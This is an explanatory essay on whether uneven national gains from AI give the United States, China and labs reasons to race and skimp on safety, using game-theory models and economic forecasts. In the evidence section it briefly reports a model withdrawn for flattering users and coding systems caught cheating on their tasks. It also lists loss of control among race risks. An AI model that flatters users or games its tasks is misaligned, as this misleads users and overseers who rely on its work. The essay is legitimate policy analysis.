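# How uneven national gains from AI shape incentives to cut safety corners

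## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

Some countries expect to gain far more from artificial intelligence (AI) than others. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, known as frontier AI, and many people in both countries believe that whoever stays ahead will win a lasting advantage in wealth, military strength and influence. This belief could lead to a "race", in which each state speeds up because it expects the other to gain at its expense. Both may then take less care over the safety of what they build.

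*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical model of the worry, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each has a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes a similar case about companies and countries in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He argues that developers will cut corners because AI is hard to build safely and being first brings benefits.

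Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. National gains from AI will be uneven.
2. States that expect uneven gains hurry.
3. Hurry lowers safety investment, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time that go into lowering the chance that an AI system causes serious harm.
4. Part of the harm falls on other countries.
5. Governments act on these incentives, and put growth ahead of safety rules.

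The conclusion is that uneven gains weaken safety.

Shared harm is the damage that one country's AI does to others. Because foreigners bear part of the loss, the state has a reason to take more risk than the countries would choose together. Safety could fall without shared harm, but a state that bore all the damage from its own AI would at least weigh its gains against all the losses.

Every step of the argument can be disputed. A state might hurry simply because AI is valuable, not because it has a rival. Hurrying might also do less harm than the argument supposes. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection as Brundage, holds that the greater danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how capable their rivals are and misjudge them. Kreps thinks faster development could make the world more stable if governments can follow each other's progress through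 published test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs. Much of her case depends on this condition. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be worse off for it, and a race gives both of them a motive for secrecy.

### Three meanings of "uneven gains"

People use phrases like "uneven gains" for at least three different things. The table illustrates them with two invented countries, Arden and Brill, that are working towards the same major advance in AI. In the first row, neither country is ahead, and each expects $60 billion in extra national income if it gets there first and $40 billion if it gets there second. Each later row changes only one thing.

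| Case | Arden, if first / if second ($bn) | Brill, if first / if second ($bn) | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | Nobody |
| Wider prize gap | 60 / 10 | 60 / 10 | Nobody |
| Unequal stakes | 60 / 40 | 100 / 80 | Nobody |
| Unequal positions | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | Arden, by six months |

The prize gap is how much more a country gets if it finishes first than if it finishes second. It starts at $20 billion. If the winner can lock in customers and set the technical standards, second place might be worth only $10 billion, and the prize gap grows to $50 billion for both countries.

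Stakes are unequal when the two countries put different values on being first. Suppose first place is worth $100 billion to Brill, perhaps because it has more industries that can use the advance. Brill's prize gap is still $20 billion, because second place would be worth $80 billion to it. In practice, a country that values first place highly will often have a wide prize gap too. The distinction matters, though, because a country that expects at least $80 billion whoever wins has a great deal to lose from a disaster that wipes out all the gains.

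Unequal positions means that one country, the leader, is ahead of the other, the follower, in capability. The lead is the gap between them, measured in capability or in months. A lead changes each country's chance of winning the prizes but not the prizes themselves.

The example uses dollars because dollar amounts can be compared between countries. In game theory, a payoff number ranks outcomes for one player only, and comparing one player's numbers with another's is meaningless, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. A claim that China has higher stakes than the United States therefore needs either a common measure, such as income, or a ratio within each country, such as the value of winning relative to the harm from a disaster.

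The three meanings can create opposite incentives. A wide prize gap gives both sides a reason to hurry, while a comfortable lead may allow the leader to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. It keeps the size of the winner's advantage separate from the capability gap because the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The model has no separate variable for unequal stakes. "The winner will take nearly everything", "America has more to gain" and "America is ahead" are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

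The gap between the AI leaders and poor countries is a separate matter, and widening it need not change the leaders' incentives. Kreps quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted in 2018 that the gap between the world's haves and have-nots would widen, with the wealth going to a few companies in China and the United States. Suppose a third country, Cass, builds no frontier AI and expects $5 billion whether Arden or Brill wins. If that falls to $1 billion, Cass is worse off and the world is more unequal, but Arden and Brill face the same choice as before. Cass matters to the argument mainly because it may suffer shared harm from a race it isn't in.

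### Best replies and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the best result, given the other player's choice. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player can do better by changing alone. There can be more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be anyone's favourite outcome.

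From the starting point above, Arden and Brill each choose between holding back and racing. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth $50 billion on average. A country that races alone is certain to be first. If either races, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs each country $500 billion, which lowers each country's average by $5 billion. Each cell lists Arden's result first.

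| | Brill holds back | Brill races |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 50, 50 | 35, 55 |
| Arden races | 55, 35 | 45, 45 |

If Brill holds back, Arden gets 55 by racing and 50 by holding back. If Brill races, Arden gets 45 by racing and 35 by holding back. Arden does better by racing whatever Brill does, and the same is true for Brill. So they both race and get 45 each, although they would get 50 each if both held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried the game on two colleagues at RAND in 1950. In a single round of such a game, a promise to hold back is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

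If the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 3% and everything else stays the same, racing by either side costs both of them $15 billion on average.

| | Brill holds back | Brill races |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 50, 50 | 25, 45 |
| Arden races | 45, 25 | 35, 35 |

If Brill holds back, Arden does best by holding back too, which gives it 50 rather than the 45 it would get by racing. If Brill races, Arden does best by racing. Each country does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination game. Philosophers often call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, and both countries prefer the first.

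That is only somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma. If Arden has no idea what Brill will do and treats the options as equally likely, holding back brings an average of 37.5 and racing brings 40, so Arden races. With these numbers, Arden should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Brill will. Two countries that both want restraint can still race because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back, so being able to check on a rival matters a great deal in this game.

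### Which game the AI race resembles

Writers on AI disagree about this, largely because they put different things into the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking work that people do.) Each economy values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability down. Each therefore does better by racing, since the formula contains no term for disaster. But if the multiple is below one, two equally matched economies score higher on this formula when both race than when both hold back, so there is no dilemma unless the risk of disaster is counted.

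On the other side, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, their name for the coordination game. They reason that states which care above all about survival should fear the race, since it raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates where one game turns into the other. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the AI escapes control, and p the chance of that happening. Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, compared with zero if nobody builds, so it is the better choice only when p is below W / (W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

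In that essay, holding back means that nobody builds the system, so how bad it is to come second doesn't affect where the switch happens. If holding back instead means building more slowly, somebody still comes first, and the prize gap matters a good deal. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) takes this second approach and derives both games from one model.

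In a bleaker case, which game theorists call Deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, but over the whole race unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff once the risk passes about 13%. A government that puts the risk lower than that would see no dilemma and would not want a mutual pause.

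### Governments and firms

Arden and Brill are each a single player, whereas in real countries firms and governments act separately. Firms build frontier AI and do most of the safety work on it. Governments influence them from outside through rules, subsidies, export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and other technology abroad) and government purchasing. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices. Brundage expects the private sector to keep leading, with growing government help such as security assistance, subsidies and faster approval of data centres.

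*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their earnings. Restraint can still be an equilibrium. The firms race when the risk is low, and the leader slows down to let safety research catch up when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the players also counted the losses to society, and they think the results might carry over to the United States and China.

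A government that answers to its citizens should count more of the damage than a firm does, though it may still leave out the damage abroad. This gives it more reason for caution. But it also has motives that a firm lacks, chiefly military strength. It can also compete without reducing safety work at home, for example by using export controls to slow the follower and protect its lead.

The five-premise argument works only if one government puts pressure on another, which then passes it on to laboratories. A state might pass it on by dropping a testing rule, paying for speed, or buying from whichever firm delivers first. Firms also compete with others in their own country, so a laboratory in California may rush a release because of another laboratory there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that such competition can by itself lead firms to invest less in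 responsible development than they otherwise would.

### What would count as evidence

Cutting corners here means accepting a higher risk of harm than one would accept without a rival. Low safety investment does not prove that a developer cut corners, because the developer might have been just as careless alone. Proof requires showing that it would have accepted less risk without the rival, which nobody can observe directly.

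Brundage's evidence from 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Companies were reporting outside tests of new models that lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage allows that better-organised testing explains part of the change, but argues that if it explained everything, companies would also be fixing more of the known or easily found faults before release, and they were not. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and users caught coding systems cheating on the problems they were given. This evidence is suggestive, but new models also bring new faults, and some old ones persist because nobody knows how to fix them. Brundage's other example, weak protection against foreign spies, shows that security was poor but not that rivalry caused this.

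Companies' stated conditions for relaxing safeguards are stronger evidence. Brundage notes that in their safety policies as of mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said they might relax their safeguards if others did. These policies explicitly link a company's safeguards to what its rivals do, but they describe only what the company may do in future, and the rivals include developers at home as well as abroad.

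Timing could also be evidence that competition led a developer to cut corners, for instance if it dropped a planned test soon after a competitor's release. So could internal records in which the developer gives the competitor as the reason. For governments, the evidence would be a safety rule that officials weaken or delay while citing a foreign rival. What officials say is weak evidence by itself, because a government that wanted lighter rules anyway could also say "we must not fall behind." It would be stronger evidence if the same government tightened its rules when the rival fell back, or kept strict rules for uses of AI in which it faced no pressure from a foreign rival.

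## How unequal the national gains are expected to be

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) gives an official version of the first premise, that national gains from AI will be uneven. In it, the Council of Economic Advisers, a group of economists who advise the US president, asks whether AI will bring a second "Great Divergence". The first came during the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries began to grow much faster than everyone else. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the president's annual Economic Report of April 2026, covers the same question in much the same text.

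### What the White House forecasts

Neither document forecasts how far countries will diverge. Both list nine outside estimates of how much AI will raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, 0.9–1.6% over ten years, is among the lowest. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated 7%. A 2024 paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated 20–45% for the United States, assuming that AI affects every industry at least a little.

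The Council gives the range of estimates as 1% to more than 45%, but these figures measure different things. The 45%, from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, is an annual growth rate for a world in which machines can do every human job. An economy growing at that rate would be about 41 times as large after ten years. The other estimates are increases in the level of GDP, most of them spread over about a decade, and they assume that AI only partly replaces human labour.

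Five of the nine estimates are for the United States, four are for the world, and none is for China or any other single country. One of the studies, by Alonso and colleagues, examines divergence between countries. It estimates a long-run US gain of 4.7–19.5%. The high figure applies if AI mostly replaces less-skilled workers, which would also widen the gap between countries. Otherwise, the list shows how much economists disagree about the size of the gains but contains almost no information about who will get them.

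On most of its indicators of AI investment, performance and adoption, the Council ranks the United States first, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for China. The United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems by 2024 and had about 74% of the computing capacity for AI in May 2025.

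Some of these figures overstate the American lead. The private total excludes government spending on AI, which was an estimated $56 billion in China in 2025. The data behind the 74% cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The Council itself calls the performance gap between countries' best models relatively small. It cites a Microsoft estimate that seven countries have a model in the top 200 and that Israel, the last of the seven, is 11 months behind the United States.

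Adoption is spread still more evenly across countries. The United States accounts for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude the most per person. Middle-income countries made up half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries made up less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution rests partly on spending. US investment in railways rose from 0.2% of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854. US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is now about 2.5% of GDP. A paper described in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that it will average 3.63% a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecoms booms reached. Spending on this scale shows that investors expect large returns, but not which countries will receive them.

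The Council also compares actual growth rates. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1% for the G7 group of rich economies. This is weak evidence because the partnership includes countries as different as Japan and Qatar, Japan is in both groups, and the members could have grown faster for many reasons besides AI.

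### What AI has added so far

According to the Council, AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". But in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

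Imports explain most of the difference. Furman used a large economic model from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By late 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP (the match with the Council's figure is a coincidence). But about three-quarters of the spending went on imports, including close to 90% of the money for computers. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a server from Taiwan is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. Without the imports, roughly 0.3% of GDP remains. The model also includes the Federal Reserve raising interest rates in response to the boom, which holds back housing and other investment.

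The Council attributes its 1.3% to its own calculations and gives no breakdown. The figure appears to be a growth contribution, which adds up the extra investment without subtracting the imports. Furman did a similar calculation and found that annualised growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% without data centres and information-processing technology (reported in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This method removes the servers from investment but leaves their cost in the import bill, which makes the economy without them look weaker than it would have been.

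The two estimates also cover different periods and use different units. An annual rate of 1.3% over six months raises GDP by about 0.65%, but a footnote in the Council's report describes the full 1.3% as the effect on the level of GDP.

Neither figure includes productivity gains, the main reason to expect AI to make a country richer. So the Council's figure can't rule out the low estimates, which concern lasting gains over about a decade. A building boom can raise GDP this year but add little to it later if the data centres prove less useful than their owners hoped.

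Productivity gains from AI are hard to see so far. Furman calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect small, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, and that grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

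*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses a different method and reaches a far larger estimate. Based on records of how people in many countries use Claude, it values the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. That figure is the wage value of the saved hours. The time adds to output only if people use it productively, and some of them may just finish work earlier. Gains can also arrive late. The Council points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, so a small effect in 2026 is compatible with a large one later.

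### Forecasts that compare countries

AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, according to *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). The estimate comes from a model of the world economy in which many industries adjust to one another. The model accounts for how much of each economy's work AI can affect, how well prepared the economy is, and how easily it can get the technology. Better preparation and access would help the poorer countries but would probably not close the gap.

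World GDP rises by nearly 4% after ten years in the case with high productivity growth, according to a summary of these scenarios from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The United States gains 5.4%, emerging markets 3.0–3.5% and low-income countries 2.7%. In the cautious case, world GDP rises by only 1.3% over the same period. Both cases assume that no country restricts access to AI technology, so they leave out export controls.

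These gaps are large in dollars but modest as differences in growth. Furman's spending figures imply a US GDP of about $34 trillion, so a 5.4% gain would be worth roughly $1.8 trillion a year. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports IMF growth forecasts for 2026 of 4.5% for China and 2.3% for the United States. At those rates, China gains about as much ground on the United States in one year of ordinary growth as the United States gains on emerging markets from ten years of AI in the model. On these numbers, AI would slightly slow poorer countries' catching up, but would fall far short of causing a second Great Divergence.

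The OECD's estimates vary much more between countries than the IMF's. *AI meets trade*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, uses a model with many countries and industries to estimate gains in income per person over ten years for members of the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. Compounded over a decade, the gains range from about 1% to nearly 10%. The sample leaves out most of the poorest countries.

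A third approach is to look for patterns in growth by industry, as Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues did for the BIS across 16 industries in 56 economies. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, they conclude that AI helps most in industries that depend on knowledge and skilled labour, and helps more in countries with good digital infrastructure, clear rules and skilled workers. Rich countries have more of these industries and better conditions for using AI, so they are likely to gain more in the short run.

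All three agree on the direction, but they share much of their reasoning, since each predicts larger gains from AI where there is more office work and better preparation. The evidence is also thinner than the number of citations suggests. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a single study for its statement that rich countries could gain more than twice as much as poor ones.

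None of these estimates concerns AI that could do most human work. An IMF workshop in December 2025 came closer. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 50 economists and AI specialists discussed two scenarios in which AI can do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s, one where firms adopt it slowly and one where they adopt it quickly. The participants expected advanced economies to gain most in both, especially the United States, because the main AI companies are there. These are informed opinions, and nobody at the workshop calculated the size of the gap.

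### What widens the gap

Chips and data centres are the most visible source of unequal gains. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North", which has the advanced chips on its territory, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. Governments in the Compute North can tax the chips and the companies that use them, and can decide who gets access. A country that rents chips may still use AI heavily, but it has to pay foreigners and depends on their permission.

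Profits could concentrate in the same places. Training a leading model costs a lot upfront. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, according to the Council. But serving each additional customer costs little, which gives a few large firms an advantage. Barhoumi and colleagues warn of "winner-take-most" results, in which a few companies and their home countries get the extra profits. Investors seem to expect something similar. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT.

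A country's expected gains also depend on its mix of jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates an AI exposure score for 141 countries by taking estimates of how much of the work in each occupation AI could speed up and averaging them across the country's workers. Luxembourg, which has many bankers, scores 0.37, while Burundi, which has many subsistence farmers, scores 0.14. Office and professional jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

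A high exposure score can mean higher productivity, lost jobs or both, so exposure is only a rough guide to gains, though it does predict adoption. In Murugan and colleagues' data, a country that scores 0.10 higher has about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person, and the share of its people who use generative AI is 19 percentage points higher. Poor countries also face obstacles that the mix of jobs doesn't capture. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, lists weak digital infrastructure, low levels of education and a lack of finance. Fan and Nguyen find that where people in poor countries do use AI, a small professional group produces almost all of the value.

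Some countries could lose from AI as well as gain less than others. Barhoumi and colleagues describe how cheap robots might bring factories back to rich countries and prevent poorer countries from growing through exports, as many have done. Murugan and colleagues point to the money that migrants send home. This money makes up about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and most of it comes from the United States. If AI costs those migrants their jobs, their families lose income even if nobody at home uses AI.

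AI's effect on research is the hardest mechanism to forecast. A country with better AI can use it to make discoveries, including how to build better AI, so a small lead could grow. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, progress levels off if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search; otherwise, growth could become explosive. None of the country estimates above gives a separate figure for this effect, although it could make being first worth far more than any of them indicates.

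### What narrows the gap

Developers of open-weight models publish their trained models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the developer. This limits how much leading companies can charge and gives countries without a frontier developer a model to build on. Carollo and colleagues report that many open-weight models come from China and are improving quickly. In the first half of 2026, under 6% of American consumers who use AI and under 6% of American businesses in one survey used open-weight models, but use was growing fast on services that let skilled users switch between models to save money.

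Open-weight models spread the benefits of using AI more than the benefits of owning it. A hospital in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips, electricity and staff who know how to run it. The leader may also keep a better model for itself. Open release therefore shrinks the prize gap more if the prize is profit from selling AI services than if it is a military advantage that depends on being a few months ahead.

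Fast imitation works in a similar way and needs no cooperation from the leader. The seventh-placed country is 11 months behind the United States, whereas other technologies took decades to spread. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year, so a follower can match last year's best model with much less computing power than the leader needed.

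Foreign users gain even when they buy from the leader. Suppose an accountant in Brazil pays $20 a month for an American chatbot that saves five hours of work. The accountant keeps any value above the $20. As AI gets cheaper, users keep more of its value, and the Council reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling at least ninefold each year. More than 80% of visits to ChatGPT come from outside the United States, so much of this benefit goes abroad.

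Equipment purchases already spread some of the money to other countries, because the imports that reduce Furman's estimate for the United States are those countries' exports. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the top exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the rest of the world fell slightly short. South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5%, while the IMF had expected 1.8%.

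This narrows the gap between the United States and a handful of Asian exporters, though probably by less than the trade figures suggest, because American companies design many of the chips that Asian factories make. Most poor countries sell nothing that a data centre needs. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the strongest economies combine deep ties to the AI hardware trade with little exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. Many low-income countries have neither advantage. The number of countries that produce 95% of the world's growth fell from 54 in April to 32 in October, but the war and the AI boom both contributed to the drop, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

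### Which gap the forecasts measure

A race between the United States and China depends on what each expects to gain or lose against the other, but most of the forecasts compare rich countries with poor ones. Fortune reports that in the IMF's trade data, the United States and China are on the same side, together accounting for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment.

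The evidence on China is thin. Murugan and colleagues have no score for it because the job data they need are missing. If China gained as much as the IMF model expects of emerging markets, its gain after ten years would be about two percentage points of GDP smaller than that of the United States. This is a guess by analogy, and a poor one if China's large AI industry makes it unlike other emerging markets. The Council's indicators compare the two countries directly, but they measure unequal positions in money, chips and models, and a country can be ahead in these without gaining more from AI.

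None of these sources measures the prize gap, which is how much more a country gains from AI if its own companies are ahead than if its rival's are. Suppose Arden is forecast to gain 5% of GDP from AI and Brill 3%. If Brill got there first, Arden might still gain 4.8%, or it might gain nothing, and the forecast is consistent with both. Arden has almost no economic reason to hurry in the first case and a strong one in the second. A forecaster would have to estimate each country's gains both with its own companies ahead and with its rival's ahead to distinguish these cases. The forecasts give only one number per country, so they also can't show whether one country has more at stake in being first than another.

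The first premise is therefore only partly supported. Rich, well-prepared countries will probably gain more from AI than poor ones, at least at first. But no comparable estimate supports the claim that matters more for a race, which is that whichever of the two leaders comes first will gain far more than the other. The forces that narrow the gap give some reason to doubt this claim for ordinary commercial gains. The main reason to take it seriously is that AI could speed up its own development.

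### What governments believe about the gap

Governments act on the gap they expect, which may be very different from the real one. In the first game between Arden and Brill, both raced because each expected first place to be worth $20 billion more than second. If the true difference were $4 billion, a country that raced alone would gain $2 billion on average by securing first place and lose $5 billion from the added risk of disaster. Each country would then do best to hold back if the other did. But if both governments still expected a $20 billion difference, both would race, and each would be worse off than if both had held back.

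American officials write as if the gap were wide. The Council's report refers to "American AI dominance" and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. It also claims to have ruled out the lowest growth estimates, and a reader who accepts this will expect larger gains than the evidence supports. The Council suggests that growth from AI may be especially important to China now that its once-rapid economic growth has slowed. If American officials take this to mean that China will race hard, they have a reason to hurry, whatever China's leaders think.

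Financial markets give mixed evidence about how large the gains will be. The value of the seven companies in Furman's comparison has more than tripled since ChatGPT launched. But if investors expected explosive growth soon, they should also push up real interest rates (rates after inflation), and Barhoumi and colleagues see little sign of this.

The Council's report also argues for deregulation, so its language may not reflect what officials privately believe. Government spending is better evidence of their beliefs, but it is ambiguous. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund has set up an AI company with a $10 billion venture fund, though few people expect the country to overtake the United States or China. A government may spend like this because it thinks AI is worth having even if another country leads, without believing that the leader will get nearly all the gains.

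## How the gap between first and second place affects racing

A government that expects a wide prize gap has reason to race only if racing raises its chance of coming first enough to justify the added danger. Abraham and colleagues combine these considerations in one formula. In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to hold back or race towards AGI, and exactly one of them develops it. That country receives A and the other receives B, so the prize gap is A − B. If either races, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and great-power conflict.

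In the earlier games, Arden was certain to come first if it raced alone. Here a cautious country beats a hasty one with probability x, which is less than one half. If both countries make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first.

### When racing pays

Suppose Brill holds back. Arden can expect 0.5A + 0.5B if it holds back too, and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it races. The difference is what Arden gains by racing:

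(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first term is the increase in Arden's chance of coming first, multiplied by the prize gap. Arden does better by racing if this product is larger than c.

If Brill races, both countries pay c whatever Arden does, so the cost doesn't affect Arden's decision. Arden gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing, which is positive whenever first place is worth more than second. So racing is always the best reply to racing. Whether racing is also the best reply to restraint depends on the prize gap. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if it is and a coordination game otherwise.

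The table gives Arden's results when A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10.

| | Second place worth 40 | Second place worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 80 |
| Only Arden races | 72 | 78 |
| Both race | 60 | 70 |
| Only Brill races | 48 | 62 |

Racing alone raises Arden's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. When second place is worth 40, this improvement is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the cost of 10, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When second place is worth 60, the improvement is worth only 0.2 × 40 = 8, and they are in a coordination game. The game changes from one type to the other when the value of second place passes 50.

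The prize gap still matters after the switch, because it determines how confident each country must be that the other will hold back. Arden should hold back only if it believes the chance that Brill will do the same is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 80% when second place is worth 60 and 40% when it is worth 80.

The total value of AI does not affect the incentive to race in this model. Adding 1,000 to both A and B leaves the formula's result unchanged, so even if AI is worth trillions, that alone is not a reason to race. This holds only if c is fixed, which it would not be if a disaster wiped out the gains themselves.

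Abraham and colleagues also assume that the cost, c, is the same whether one country races or both do. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger, which would change the result. Suppose second place is worth 60 and the cost is 10 with one racer but 20 with two. If Brill races, Arden gains 8 by joining in but adds 10 to its own costs, so it does better to stay out. They also consider that the follower might learn so much from the leader that second place is worth more than first. Neither country would then want to hurry.

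### Racing over many rounds

Countries can change course as they go, so Abraham and colleagues add a version with repeated rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with some probability. If it doesn't arrive, the countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have and go on to the next round.

In the simpler case, each country sticks to one strategy throughout. Let r be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if a country earns more per round under mutual restraint than it would by racing alone, by a margin of at least:

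r/(1 − r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

With second place worth 40, the term in square brackets is 2. If r is 50%, countries must earn at least 2 more per round from caution than from racing. If r is 10%, about 0.22 more is enough, because the countries expect to receive interim returns for a long time.

But a lone racer could easily earn more before the race ends, since better products win customers. With second place worth 60, restraint is possible in the single game. In the repeated game with r at 10%, restraint breaks down if the lone racer earns just 0.23 more per round. These interim returns work like a second, smaller prize gap, and they matter more the longer the race lasts.

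In the other case, countries respond to each other. Both hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race permanently. This threat can be a strong deterrent. One example is the prisoner's dilemma in which second place is worth 40, with r at 10% and interim returns that don't depend on what the countries do. If Arden starts racing, its better chance of coming first is worth 12, but there is only a 10% chance that AGI arrives before Brill responds, so Arden gains 1.2 on average. It loses the full 10 no matter when AGI arrives. Restraint holds unless AGI is more than 83% likely to arrive before Brill reacts. In practice, restraint therefore depends on how quickly each country would notice that the other had sped up.

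Repeating the game doesn't always encourage cooperation, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts with a game played once, in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating that game strengthens the incentives to compete, as do sudden new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

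### How much safety a team gives up

Racing is all or nothing in these models. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e, which Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity", is the prize gap as a share of the difference in payoff between success and disaster.

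When a team lowers its safety level slightly, it wins a little more often. Each extra win is worth e, the gap in value between first and second place, multiplied by the chance that the AI works. But the team also runs a higher risk that its AI will fail whenever it would have won anyway. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and no team knows its own or anyone else's, the two effects balance at a safety level of 1/(en), where n is the number of teams. If en is 1 or less, teams choose full safety.

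When e is 1, meaning that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50%. It falls to 33% when e is 0.75 and to zero when e is 0.5. With five teams, it is 80% when e is 1 and still 60% when e is 0.5. A modest gap between first and second place can therefore be harmless when two countries compete but dangerous when several laboratories do.

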